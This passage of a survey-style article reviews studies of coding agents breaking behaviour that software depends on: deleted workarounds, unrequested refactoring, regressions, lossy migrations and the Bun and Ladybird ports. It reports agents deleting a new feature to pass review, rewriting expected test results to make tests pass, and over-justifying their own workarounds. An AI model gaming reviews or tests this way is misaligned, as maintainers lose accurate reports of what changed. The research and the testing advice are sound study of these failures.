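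An agent that keeps only documented behaviour still has to find out what a line of code does, because the contract promises a result and doesn't list the code that produces it. Suppose a booking site promises to show guests the day they booked, and its code writes dates with slashes instead of hyphens so that old versions of Safari can read them. The slashes also keep the date right in New York, so removing them would break the promise even after the site stops supporting those versions of Safari.

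## How often agents break behaviour that others rely on

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often coding agents delete compatibility workarounds. A count would need a collection of lines known to be workarounds, which is hard to build because the reasons for such lines are mostly found outside the repository. Researchers have instead measured things that a program can detect, such as renamed functions, failing tests and unneeded edits. Each of these measures detects only some of the deleted workarounds.

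### Breaking changes in Python projects

*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of breaking changes by agents and people. It uses pull requests by both from AIDev, a public collection, and is limited to Python projects with at least 100 stars on GitHub. It includes pull requests that added features, fixed bugs, improved performance, refactored code or did chores such as updating dependencies. Without tests and examples, the sample contains 23,333 file patches from agents and 36,991 from people, where a file patch is the set of changes that one commit makes to one file.

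Their program rebuilt the code before and after each change and looked for 17 patterns that can break other people's programs, such as removing a public function or changing its parameters. It doesn't check whether anybody uses the function, so they call the results potential breaking changes. Two of the researchers each checked the same 94 of the 3,538 detections by hand. One confirmed 90 and the other 88. The program therefore raises few false alarms, but they didn't test how many breaking changes it misses.

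The table gives the share of file patches with a potential breaking change:

| Task | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All tasks | 3.45% | 7.40% |

Ferdous and colleagues conclude that agents are safer than people when writing new code and riskier when maintaining old code. They group performance work with new code, but agents' rate of breaking changes there was more than four times people's. It may be more accurate to say that agents did worse than people on the three tasks in which developers usually want working code to keep behaving the same way.

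The overall human rate of 7.40% is possible only if at least 85% of the human patches came from feature work, so the human rates for the other tasks rest on a small part of the sample. The human pull requests were also much larger, with about 36 file patches each, compared with about five for agents. Human pull requests that broke something did so in roughly 13 file patches on average, compared with one or two for agents. A few large redesigns, which their owners may have planned and announced, could account for much of the human total of breaking patches.

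Among the agents, Claude Code had the highest rate (5.10%) and OpenAI Codex the lowest (2.62%), with Cursor, Devin and GitHub's Copilot in between. Developers may have given these agents different kinds of work, so the order doesn't show which is safest. Ferdous and colleagues name the products but not the models inside them. They had the data by December 2025, so it includes no models released in 2026.

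The paper also reports confidence scores for agent pull requests, on a scale that goes up to 10. Nearly all the scores were 8, 9 or 10. The rate of potential breaking changes was 3.94% at a score of 8, 3.96% at 9 and 3.16% at 10. A reviewer who skipped the pull requests with a score of 10 would miss more than half of the potential breaking changes, because most pull requests had that score. The paper doesn't explain how the scores were produced, so they may not measure how sure an agent was that its change was safe.

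### Changes inside a function

The method compares the outside of a function (its name, its parameters and so on) and mostly ignores what the function does. Suppose the booking site had a Python version of `parseDay`. The program would treat edits to it as follows:

| Edit | Potential breaking change? |
|---|---|
| Rename the function | Yes |
| Remove one of its parameters | Yes |
| Delete an old name kept for outside callers | Yes |
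| Delete the step that swaps hyphens for slashes | No |
| Reword an error message | No |

The method detects the removal of one kind of compatibility workaround, an old name kept for outside callers, but it can't distinguish accidental removals from planned ones. It would miss the removal of nearly every other workaround described so far, including the empty assembly statement and the special treatment of SimCity, because deleting them leaves function names and parameters unchanged.

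*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers 1,262 performance problems that six agents tried to fix in 582 projects. The researchers re-ran 30 of the fixes that maintainers had merged, and 14 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that no test covered. By comparison, Ferdous and colleagues' program flagged about 4% of agents' performance patches. The two figures use different units, since a fix can contain several file patches, but a gap this large suggests that most changes in behaviour leave the interface alone.

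With only thirty fixes, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 30% and 64%, even if the researchers had drawn them at random. Some of the changes may also be harmless or deliberate. The sample still matters because these fixes had passed review in real projects. Maintainers also didn't seem to object to deletions, which made up 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes and 15% in rejected ones.

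Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had models repair small planted faults. Five models produced 530 repairs that passed the tests but rewrote far more code than necessary. In 35% of these, the model had changed the function's outputs, its side effects or whether it modified the data it received. The 530 repairs were the ones that rewrote the most code, so the figure would be lower for repairs in general.

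### Refactoring inside other work

Reviewers are more likely to miss a lost workaround when the pull request is meant to do something else. Even the kernel's tracing patch, which had only one purpose, dropped an attribute in what everyone took for a simple conversion.

Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Refactoring*, used a tool that recognises about 100 kinds of refactoring in Java, such as renaming a variable or moving a method to another class. They found 51,412 refactorings in 14,998 commits by agents. About 63% of these were in commits that the agent had described as refactoring. The other 37% were in commits with some other stated purpose. (Ferdous and colleagues cite an earlier version of the work, which put this share at over 53%.)

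An unannounced refactoring may still be necessary. If a requested feature needs an extra piece of information, the agent has to add a parameter somewhere, which the tool counts as a refactoring. So the 37% measures how much restructuring reviewers have to discover for themselves, but not how much of it was unwanted.

When agents did announce a refactoring, their most common reasons were to make the code easier to maintain (52.5%) or easier to read (28.1%). Both aims put workarounds at risk. A line that swaps hyphens for slashes, or a branch for one customer's browser, makes a function harder to read, so an agent can truthfully describe removing it as a simplification.

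Agents also put more kinds of work into one pull request. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) matched pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in the first two months after its release to others that the same developers had made without it. In a sample of merged pull requests classified by hand, 39.9% of those made with Claude Code had more than one purpose, against 12.2% of the others. The most common combinations were a feature, a refactoring or a bug fix together with tests. Most reviewers would welcome the tests, so the difference overstates how often agents mixed in changes that could do harm. But refactoring was also more common with Claude Code, at 24.9% of pull requests against 14.9%.

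*Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents made unrequested refactorings less often than developers did. It examined 3,691 patches that agents wrote for 128 reported problems in Java projects, none of which was mainly a request for refactoring. Only 21% of the agents' patches contained any refactoring, compared with 37% of the developers' patches for the same problems. Developers averaged 1.75 refactorings per patch and agents 0.66. In about a tenth of cases, the agent refactored and the developer did not.

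All 12 models in that comparison are out of date. They include Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and Llama 4 Maverick. Many of their patches also failed to solve the problem, and a model that can't fix a fault may not get as far as tidying the code around it.

Averages like these also don't show the worst cases. Tian and colleagues describe a GitHub pull request in which a developer wanted three lines of dead code removed, and the agent changed 16,881 lines in 89 files. A rare edit of that size could remove more workarounds than hundreds of ordinary edits, and nobody is likely to read it closely enough to notice.

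### Unneeded edits by newer models

Among these studies, Goel and colleagues tested the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer did, but 61% of the edits that the task didn't need were tests and 13% were documentation. When the researchers looked only at code, agents kept their edits about as small as developers did.

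Agents left more unneeded code on longer tasks. DeepSWE is a set of 113 large programming tasks in five languages, most of them feature requests. About 20% of the code blocks in agents' patches for DeepSWE were unneeded, compared with 11% on SWE-bench Verified. In developers' patches for the DeepSWE tasks, 21.5% were unneeded.

Models that solve more tasks don't necessarily edit more narrowly. On DeepSWE, they tended to leave more unneeded code, while on SWE-bench Verified there was no clear relation. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks per task, compared with 0.34 for Sonnet. A team that picks an agent by success rate alone would miss this difference, which could matter a good deal in an old program with many workarounds.

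Comparing agents' patches with developers' patches requires a good human patch for each task. Planted faults allow a stricter standard because researchers know the smallest repair. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, GPT-5.1-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking passed more than 76% of the tests, but fewer than 45% of their edits were needed, even when the researchers told them to change as little as possible. OpenAI and DeepSeek have since released newer models.

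### Choosing what to delete

An unneeded edit can add code as easily as remove it. Two studies look specifically at deletion, although neither involves workarounds.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to fix any problems that a pull request introduced. Anthropic's Fable removed the pull request's new feature in 44 of 125 runs (35%), Sonnet in 31 and Haiku in 13. Deleting the feature gets rid of the problem and is the quickest way to a clean review. When the researcher added an automatic check for deletions, agents usually kept the feature and rewrote the faulty code.

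Deleting a feature that nobody has used yet does little damage outside the project, but an agent faces much the same choice when a tool flags a workaround. Roeckx removed the essential line from Debian's OpenSSL to stop Valgrind's warnings, and an agent told to clear a list of warnings may delete a line for the same reason. The experiment doesn't show how often agents would do this, because they may be more careful with code that was there before they started.

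*Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents only on deleting code. Logging code records what a program is doing, and developers remove it when the records are no longer worth keeping. The researchers gave agents code from which developers had later removed some logging, and compared the agents' changes with the developers'. Almost all of the agents' code was valid, but agents often removed different lines than the developers had, or changed unrelated code. The developers' choice isn't the only reasonable one, but an agent needs some knowledge of how people use a program to decide which log messages are obsolete, and more to decide which workarounds are.

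### Regressions over many rounds

Real projects change continually, so a small risk in each edit adds up. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 100 pairs of versions from 68 Python projects. The versions in each pair were an average of 233 days and 71 commits apart.

An agent starts with the earlier version and tries to make it pass the later version's tests. In each round, one copy of the model, the architect, reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements. Another copy, the programmer, changes the code to meet them. The tests run again, and the process repeats for up to 20 rounds. Chen and colleagues count a regression whenever a test that passed before a change fails after it.

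The tests covered 18 models from eight companies. Most models finished fewer than a quarter of the tasks without a regression. Only two, both from Anthropic's Claude Opus series, managed more than half. The regression rate per round may be quite low, however. If every task lasted 20 rounds, a model with an independent 7% chance of causing a regression in each round would finish only 23% of its tasks without one.

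These regressions are more serious than a failed test usually is, because the tests come from the later version, so the agent broke something that the project's developers still wanted months afterwards. However, an agent may have repaired some regressions in a later round. Developers also break tests partway through a change, and Chen and colleagues give no figure for people doing the same work. The count also excludes any workaround that an agent deleted if it had no test.

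Newer models from each company consistently did better on the benchmark's main score, which is based on how many tests the code passes over the rounds. Many of the 18 models now have successors, including GLM-5, one of the strongest, which has been followed by GLM 5.2. The regression figures therefore probably overstate the problem for current models, though nobody has published newer figures.

### Quirks lost in migrations

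The clearest examples of agents failing to preserve odd behaviour come from *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026), which asked agents to move 20 real projects to a different language, framework, platform or build system without changing what the software did. One task was to rewrite a C library in Rust, and another was to make the database SQLite run on WASI, an environment with fewer services than an ordinary operating system. Agents had six to 30 hours for each project.

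Hong and colleagues checked the results in three stages. First, a model read the code to confirm that the agent had replaced the old technology, since an agent that changes nothing would pass every test of behaviour. Next, they ran 130,118 checks whose correct answers they had recorded from the original programs. Finally, six other agents each spent an hour trying to write a test that passed on the original and failed on the new version.

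Of 520 runs, 340 completed the migration. In 252 of those, the new program failed at least one of the recorded checks. The six agents found a difference in 60 of the remaining 88. That left 28 with no detected difference, so about 92% of the completed migrations changed the software's behaviour in a way that a test could demonstrate.

Most of the new programs were nearly right. Some 58% of the completed migrations passed at least 99% of the recorded checks, and several runs failed just one. What went missing was often a quirk of the kind that Hyrum's law is about:

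- The original go-yaml, a library that reads a common format for settings files, accepts a comma as the decimal point in a time, because the Go function it calls does. It therefore reads `2001-12-14T21:59:43,10Z` as a time. A version in the language Zig read it as ordinary text, so a program that expected a time would get the wrong type of data.
- ChartMuseum, a server that stores software packages, has two ways of handling an upload and chooses between them by reading a header. The original stops reading at the first space or semicolon. The new version stopped only at a semicolon, so a request with one extra space went to the wrong handler.
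- In a web application that agents moved from Vue to React, the home page's address originally ended in `/#/`. Runs by four different models passed 21,768 of 21,769 checks and failed only the one for this address. The change would break people's bookmarks and shared links.

The first two quirks came from the language's library and the old framework, not from any strange-looking line in the project's own code, so an agent could reproduce every line of that code and still lose them. The person who wrote the checks for ChartMuseum hadn't known about its quirk, which came to light only because an agent compared the two versions.

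These results are more worrying than the figures for ordinary edits, because the agents had instructions to preserve behaviour exactly. But the standard is very strict. A maintainer might regard the comma in a time as a bug and be happy to lose it, and Hong and colleagues didn't ask whether anybody relied on the behaviour that changed. They also give no results for people, who would surely lose some quirks too in a migration of this size.

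Claude Opus 5 did best, producing 5 acceptable migrations out of 20 in its strongest configuration. The other models were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.2. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, and OpenAI has released its GPT-6 models. Newer models may lose fewer quirks when migrating programs, but they will probably also find more differences when checking them. As a checker, Opus 5 found differences in more than half of the 88 programs, while weaker models found them in about a quarter. Some of the 28 accepted migrations may therefore contain differences that nobody has found.

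### Estimating the rate for workarounds

These percentages are all shares of patches, pull requests, tasks or runs. Nobody recorded how many workarounds the agents came across, so the percentages don't show what share of workarounds agents delete. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 patches, 20 of which touch code with a needed workaround, and it deletes five of the workarounds. It has removed a workaround in 0.5% of its patches but in 25% of the cases where it could have done so.

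The comparisons with people are more useful. Agents did about as well as developers or better on most measures, which is evidence against the idea that they are unusually destructive in general. Ferdous and colleagues found that agents did worse in refactoring, chores and performance work, where they are likely to meet old workarounds. But the agents' rate was only about 1.5 times the human rate for refactoring and 1.9 times for chores, and the comparison uses a small human sample and is about interfaces. These results are a reason to review agents' maintenance work more closely, but they are weak evidence about workarounds.

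A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could collect workarounds whose reasons are documented, such as WebKit's quirks, and give agents ordinary tasks in the same files. They could then count how many workarounds remain, with and without the explanatory comments, and give the same tasks to developers who don't know the code.

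## Whether tests catch a removed workaround

After editing code, an agent usually runs the project's tests and treats a pass as evidence that nothing broke. But a test can detect a break only if it runs the edited code in conditions where the edit makes a difference and checks the result. Unlike most tests of ordinary features, tests of code that contains a workaround often don't create those conditions or check the result.

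### Why a passing suite is weak evidence

A workaround matters only when the faulty browser, compiler or device is present, and the agent's sandbox rarely contains it. If an agent deletes the empty assembly statement from the Linux kernel and tests the result with a version of GCC that does not have the bug, the kernel works as before, so even good tests cannot catch the problem. Similarly, thousands of tests of an operating system's memory allocator could miss the removal of a workaround for SimCity if none of them ran the game.

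Tests can miss the removal of bug-for-bug behaviour because developers write them for what a program should do. If the date library had a test for the length of June, somebody would have noticed long ago that it gives June 31 days. No test covered the bug, so it survived, and no test fails when an agent corrects it and breaks the payroll program that relies on it.

A project's tests also tend to reach only the code that the project itself uses. In *SemaDiff*, Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) studied 183 commits that included some refactoring, from seven Java projects. For each commit, a model wrote a small class that called the changed code, then wrote tests to run on both the old and new versions. A difference in results showed that the commit had changed behaviour. Of the behaviour changes found this way, tests that went through the project's existing callers exposed about 15%,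 and those that went through the newly written callers exposed about 98%. In half the cases nothing in the project called the changed code, which is common in libraries because their callers are in other projects.

One commit in an Apache library shows what such tests can miss:

```java
// before
final List<String> list = new ArrayList<>(tokens.length);
Collections.addAll(list, tokens);
return list;

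// after
return Arrays.asList(tokens);
```

The old code copies an array into a new list, which gives the caller an independent list, although the copy looks like wasted effort. The shorter version returns a fixed-size view of the library's own array, so a program that adds an item to the list now gets an error, and a program that changes an item also changes the library's data. A test that only reads the list passes with either version.

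*Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 87 papers and related records, likewise concludes that passing tests doesn't by itself show that two programs behave the same.

### Changes that fuzzing found and tests missed

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. Dristi and Dwyer (2026) used it in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* to measure how often models change a program's behaviour when they tidy its code. They asked six models to make 364 short Python programs and functions either simpler or faster, and told them to return the original if they couldn't do so safely.

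The fuzzer generated inputs from rules describing what each program accepts, such as a list of positive numbers. GPT-4 had worked out these rules for an earlier study, and people had checked them. The fuzzer produced 2,000 inputs for each function and 1,000 for each complete program, and ran the original and rewritten code on all of them. Dristi and Dwyer counted a rewrite as equivalent only if every output matched.

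About 3,500 rewrites ran without errors or timeouts, and 26% of them changed the program's behaviour. The share ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral, with CodeLlama, StarChat2, Qwen-2.5 and Olmo-3 in between. Simplifying code changed its behaviour about as often as speeding it up, even though simplifying usually takes less restructuring.

The programs came from three standard collections, each with its own tests:

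| Collection | Average tests per problem | Rewrites that changed behaviour | Share of these that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 22% | 21% |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 25% | 22% |
| APPS | 21.2 | 32% | 22% |

APPS has seven times as many tests per problem as MBPP, but its tests missed the same share of behaviour changes. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many APPS tests follow similar paths through the code. In all, 202 rewrites changed behaviour and still passed. If every rewrite that preserved behaviour also passed, about 7% of the passing rewrites had changed it.

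All six models are small or old by current standards, so today's agents probably change behaviour less often. The share of changes that tests missed may differ less for newer models, because it depends largely on the tests, but it is probably too low for workarounds. The tests in these collections are meant to grade solutions to an exactly stated problem, so they cover what each program is for. Hardly anyone writes such thorough tests for a workaround needed by only one company's web server.

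### Asking a model to read the change

A model can also look for changes in behaviour without running anything. Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi (2026), in *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models*, tried this on 217 refactorings of TextBlob, a small library for processing text. Rope, a conventional refactoring tool, had made the edits, so they show how well a model can check a change but not how often agents make bad ones. One of the edits removed this method:

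```python
class WordList(list):
    def extend(self, iterable):
        for e in iterable:
            self.append(e)
```

`WordList` needs its own `extend` method, though it looks redundant because Python's lists already have one. `WordList` has a custom `append` that converts plain text into `Word` objects, and Python's built-in `extend` doesn't call it. Without the method, the program still runs, but `extend` adds plain text to the list instead of `Word` objects.

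OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b saw only the changed lines and a little of the code around them, and had to decide whether the program would behave the same. A developer with ten years' experience judged the same text and found 64 edits that changed behaviour. Going by the majority of three answers, the model found 91% of these, which works out at 58. About a third of its warnings, or 29, were false alarms.

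GPT-5.2 Thinking found all 64, but it also flagged 133 edits that the developer had passed. A reviewer who used it as a filter would still have had to read 197 of the 217 edits. Not all of these extra warnings were mistakes, and many were about effects on people outside the project. For example, GPT-5.2 flagged the removal of the public method `WordList.upper()` because other programs might call it. The developer had passed the edit because no such call appeared in the text he saw. Anyone worried about downstream users would agree with the warning.

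The experiment used one library and relied on one developer's judgement, and 52 of the 64 changes came from one kind of refactoring. Oliveira and colleagues also didn't run TextBlob's tests, so it isn't clear how many of these changes the tests would have caught.

Ayub and colleagues compared having models read commits with running generated tests on them. ChatGPT classified 86% of the commits correctly by reading alone, and the tests classified 76% correctly. The tests never raised a false alarm but missed over 40% of the commits that changed behaviour. The models that only read the commits were wrong in at least 15% of their warnings. The two methods could therefore work well together, with a model flagging suspicious edits and a test then demonstrating the difference in behaviour.

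Neither method shows whether anybody needs the old behaviour. Reading is also weaker for compiler workarounds, which can be necessary because the compiler doesn't follow the rules of the programming language. The kernel needed an empty assembly statement for this reason, but Oliveira and colleagues told the models to judge each edit by the language's rules, under which deleting the statement changes nothing.

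### Four stronger checks

Developers have several checks that can catch more than an ordinary test suite. The table shows whether each would fail if somebody deleted the odd code in the four main examples:

| Check | WebKit's Typekit entry | Kernel's empty assembly statement | SimCity's allocator mode | glibc's old `memcpy` label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characterization tests | Yes | No, with a healthy compiler | Yes, if they record the mode | Yes, if they copy overlapping areas |
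| Differential testing | Yes, if the inputs include Typekit's address | No, with a healthy compiler | Only if it runs SimCity | Yes, if the inputs include overlapping areas |
| Runs on the affected platform | Yes, if Typekit still needs the entry | Yes, with code that triggers the fault | Yes, with the game itself | Yes, with a program that makes the faulty call |
| Downstream projects' own tests | Rarely | Rarely | No | Sometimes |

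A characterization test records what a program does now, whether or not it is right. Before editing, the agent picks some inputs, runs the existing code on them and saves the results as the expected answers. For the date library, one such test would be:

```python
def test_june_current_behaviour():
    # Recorded, not required. June should have 30 days.
    assert days_in_month(2026, 6) == 31
```

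If the agent later "fixes" the function, this test fails and somebody has to decide whether the change was intended. The agent must record the results before it edits the code, because a test written afterwards would record the new behaviour.

This check takes little effort and can sometimes run without the faulty system. A test that WebKit identifies itself as Chrome to Typekit would fail if an agent deleted the entry, and it wouldn't need to contact Typekit. But somebody has to choose inputs that trigger the odd behaviour. A developer recording the behaviour of `memcpy` might not think to try overlapping memory areas, because the manual forbids them. Even the huge set of recorded checks that Hong and colleagues used for their migrations missed differences that other agents then found.

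Tools can choose the inputs automatically. Randoop, for example, generates calls to a Java program's methods and saves the results as tests. When Ayub and colleagues tried it, all of its warnings were correct, but it produced tests for only 100 of the 183 commits.

Differential testing doesn't require anyone to record the right answers, so the agent can try thousands of inputs, as Dristi and Dwyer did, or use real data. The old version must still run, and anything that varies between runs, such as the current time, can cause false alarms. Running both versions on one machine also misses differences that appear only in another time zone, as with `parseDay`, or on another processor, as with `memcpy`.

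The most direct check is to run the code on the platform that made the workaround necessary. The agent installs the affected compiler or browser and confirms that the fault appears without the workaround and disappears with it. This is the only one of the four checks designed to show whether a workaround is still needed. A passing test can still mislead, since compiler faults often depend on the surrounding code and a small test may not trigger them. Rutland's test function had to match a particular pattern to trigger the fault, and it returned the wrong value even with the kernel's workaround in place. The agent also has to know which platform to install, and it may not be able to get a copy of an old device or somebody else's web server.

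Finally, developers can run the tests of the projects that depend on their code. Rust's developers do this with a tool called Crater, which builds a large number of public Rust packages with two versions of the compiler, runs each package's tests, and lists the packages that pass with the old version but fail with the new one. The comparison is essential because many packages in a collection that size are already broken.

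Crater works well for undocumented behaviour because it runs downstream packages' tests, which contain the assumptions of the compiler's users. If a hundred packages rely on a quirk, some of their tests will probably fail when it disappears, even if the compiler's developers never knew about it. But Crater can't test private code, its regular runs use Linux on one family of processors, and it can only check whether a package without tests still compiles. A similar check on glibc would have missed Flash because Adobe didn't publish the code. The maintainer of a small library can do something similar by having an agent run the tests of ten public projects that use the library, before and after a change.

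### Bun's port from Zig to Rust

Rewriting a whole program is the hardest case for any of these checks, because every line is new. Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser, is a well-documented example. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents converted its 535,496 lines from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns it. He also used one of Anthropic's models, so he has an interest in the rewrite's success.

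He had the agents translate the code file by file, following the original as closely as they could. Two other copies of the model reviewed each piece and looked for reasons it was wrong. The main check on behaviour was Bun's existing test suite, which was written in TypeScript and so could test the Rust version without being translated. On Debian Linux, the suite made almost 1.4 million checks in 60,624 tests.

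At first, 972 test files failed. Two days later 23 did, and Sumner merged the new version once all the tests passed on six combinations of operating system and processor. The tests passed on Linux almost a day before they passed on Windows, so an agent with only a Linux sandbox would have stopped too early.

Sumner nevertheless reported 19 known regressions by July 2026, all of them since fixed. One involved UTF-16, a way of storing text in units of two bytes. If a file had an odd number of bytes, the old code ignored the last one. The new code crashed the whole process. The developers restored the old behaviour with this expression, which rounds the length down to an even number:

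```rust
&buf[..buf.len() & !1]
```

An agent tidying the file could easily mistake this for a pointless calculation, and a test that uses only valid text would still pass if the agent removed it.

Another regression occurred because the agents had set the size of a block of memory to a placeholder value of 64 instead of 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects needed more, but few developers would write a test with that many files.

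Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but means something different. In Zig, Bun's `assert` function always runs the code inside its brackets. Rust omits everything inside `debug_assert!` from release builds. One of these calls also added a file to a list, so release builds never added the file, and live page updates broke in some projects. The debug version worked, and the translation would have looked faithful to a reviewer comparing the Rust code with the Zig.

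Sumner also told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, because Claude had begun to justify its own workarounds with long comments. The rule was a reasonable way to stop an agent from excusing bad code, but it could be risky for old workarounds. It would have rejected the kernel's empty assembly statement, for example, which is necessary and takes a paragraph to explain properly.

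Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics accused the developers of altering some tests so that the Rust version would pass, and that users were reporting faults the Zig version didn't have. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted any tests. The accusation and Sumner's statement could both be true, since a developer can keep a test but change its expected result.

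Anthropic put the Rust version of Bun into Claude Code in June, before that version's first stable release, and Sumner writes that barely anyone noticed. Willison (2026) confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code. Claude Code has millions of users, so this was a good test of the Bun features it needs, but it tested little of the rest of Bun.

Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, reported a small differential test that compared both versions on a script that had exposed a memory leak. The old version exceeded 900 MiB of memory after about 96 rounds, while the new one stayed near 118 MiB for 4,096 rounds. This is good evidence that the port fixed a fault, but not that it preserved the behaviour other users depended on.

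The count of 19 regressions dates from six weeks before the stable release in August. In October, Sumner's *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) announced fixes for another 166 issues, but that total doesn't separate mistakes in the port from older bugs and later changes. Separating them would be difficult because there are so many commits. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen counted 15,800 from one automated account in a single month.

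Bun's developers also run many of Node.js's own tests on every change, because Bun is meant to replace Node.js, an older program for running JavaScript. Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026) report in *Bun 1.4* that 1,517 more of these tests pass than in Bun 1.3. For one networking module, the number passing rose by 193, to 403 out of 415. These tests protect people who bring programs over from Node, but not those who rely on something that only Bun does.

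Few projects have this many tests. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, lists an extremely robust test suite among the conditions for repeating Bun's port, but the 19 regressions occurred even with such a suite.

### Ladybird's comparison of old and new

Kling (2026), in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, describes a smaller job with a stricter standard. Kling, who founded the new web browser Ladybird, used Claude Code and Codex to translate part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust in about two weeks. This part turns JavaScript into bytecode, the simple instructions that the engine carries out. Kling required the new code's bytecode to be byte-for-byte identical to the old code's.

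He reports no regressions in 52,898 tests from JavaScript's standard test suite or in 12,461 of Ladybird's own. He also browsed the web with both versions running at once and checked that they gave identical output for all the JavaScript they ran. Real websites contain odd code that test authors wouldn't think to write, so they are good inputs for differential testing.

Comparing bytecode is a much stricter test than comparing what a web page does. If the C++ version had a bug that affected its bytecode, the Rust version had to have the same bug, whether or not anybody knew about it. Kling even had the agents copy how the old code assigned temporary storage. The new version was on by default on every platform by the end of February (Ladybird, 2026).

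Ladybird's port was far smaller than Bun's, at about 25,000 lines. At Bun's rate of known regressions per line, it would have had only about one. Ladybird's task was also easier to check, because the same JavaScript should always produce the same bytecode, while much of Bun deals with networks, files and timing, where two runs of the same version can differ. These differences make it hard to tell whether Ladybird's method worked better than Bun's.

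Kling plans to simplify the Rust code once the project is ready to retire the C++ version. The developers will then lose the program they have been comparing the Rust code with, just as they start removing code that looks unnecessary. Before that, they could save the C++ version's output for a large collection of web pages, which would turn the differential test into a set of characterization tests.

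### Recording bugs as well

One objection to characterization tests is that they preserve real bugs. The test above passes only if June has 31 days. If a developer asks an agent to fix the date library, the agent may see the test fail and put the bug back.

The comment in the test is meant to prevent this by stating that the result is recorded and not required. A developer who wants to fix the bug also changes 31 to 30 in the test in the same pull request. A reviewer is much more likely to notice that change than a small edit to the date arithmetic.

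It also gives the agent an easy way to make a failing test pass. The test gives no protection if the agent rewrites the expected answer whenever it changes the code. To guard against this, a team can let agents propose changes to recorded answers but require a person to approve them. That works for a few changes, but someone faced with 500 is likely to approve them all without reading them.

Some expected results also include details that don't matter. One of Bun's tests gave it a file with 25,000 nested tables and expected an error. The test relied on 25,000 levels being too many to read, but the Rust version used less memory per level and could read the file, so the test failed. According to its title, the test was meant to check that Bun reported an error instead of crashing, and Bun didn't crash.

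For a single edit, an agent can avoid most of these problems by making the recorded tests temporary. It saves the old results before it starts, explains every difference when it finishes, and then deletes the recordings. The developer still learns that June is now missing a day, but no bug becomes a permanent requirement.

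## Whether an agent can find out why the code is there

A failing test can show an agent that it has changed a program's behaviour, but seldom shows why anyone wanted the old behaviour. An agent that follows Chesterton's fence has to find the reason before removing the code, and its chances depend on whether and where developers recorded that reason.

### Where the reason may be

| Place | Can the agent reach it? | What would make it look there? |
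|---|---|---|
| Comment beside the code | Yes | Nothing special, since it reads the comment with the code |
| Commit message | Yes, if its copy of the project includes the history | Doubt about the line, or an instruction to check |
| Bug report | Only with network access, and a login if the tracker is private | A link or number in the code or commit message |
| Name of a test | Yes | A search for the function's name, or a failing test |
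| Another project's release notes | Usually, with network access | The other project's name and a version number |
| Somebody's memory | Only by asking | Finding nothing anywhere else |

Except for the comment, an agent finds these records only if it already suspects that the line has a purpose, because otherwise it has no reason to search the history. The history may also be missing, because automated systems often download only the latest version of a project to save time.

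Yan, Zhong and colleagues, in *How do Programmers Fix Bugs as Workarounds?*, examined 200 bug reports from 81 Apache projects that developers had closed with the label "workaround". In 40% of them the problem came from another project, and in 23.5% from the programming environment, such as the operating system.

Beam is a data-processing framework that can run on another framework, Flink. When a Beam program restarted after a failure, Flink could keep old classes in memory. Beam's developers couldn't fix Flink, so they made Beam clear a cache when it starts and shuts down. A comment in the code mentions Flink and links to a bug report, where a developer explains the fault and says it should ultimately be fixed in Flink. An agent with network access could learn nearly everything it needed from that link.

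The reasons for other workarounds are harder to trace. In the cluster manager Mesos, a test failed because a thread took too long to stop, so a developer raised the time limit from 5 seconds to 10. He described a better repair in the bug report, but an agent might not look for it, because a 10-second limit doesn't seem to need explaining. Another project, Thrift, avoided a faulty library by restricting it to versions below 2.4.0. An agent updating Thrift's libraries might remove the restriction without knowing the reason, but if the fault was still there, the build would fail and the agent would find out.

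Even a bug report may not include the reason the code is there. One report that Yan and colleagues read had an uninformative title, a description that was only an error trace, and a very short discussion. They also read two related pull requests but still couldn't work out the cause. They had to ask the programmers who had handled the bug, as an agent would have had to, and one of them explained that the problem was how much memory another program, Spark, required.

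### What developers write down

Ding, Ma and colleagues studied scientific Python software, where many projects build on a few shared libraries, in *An empirical study on downstream workarounds for cross-project bugs*. Among 271 bugs that began in one project and affected another, they found 60 that the affected project had worked around. The workarounds were fairly small, with a median of 26 changed lines.

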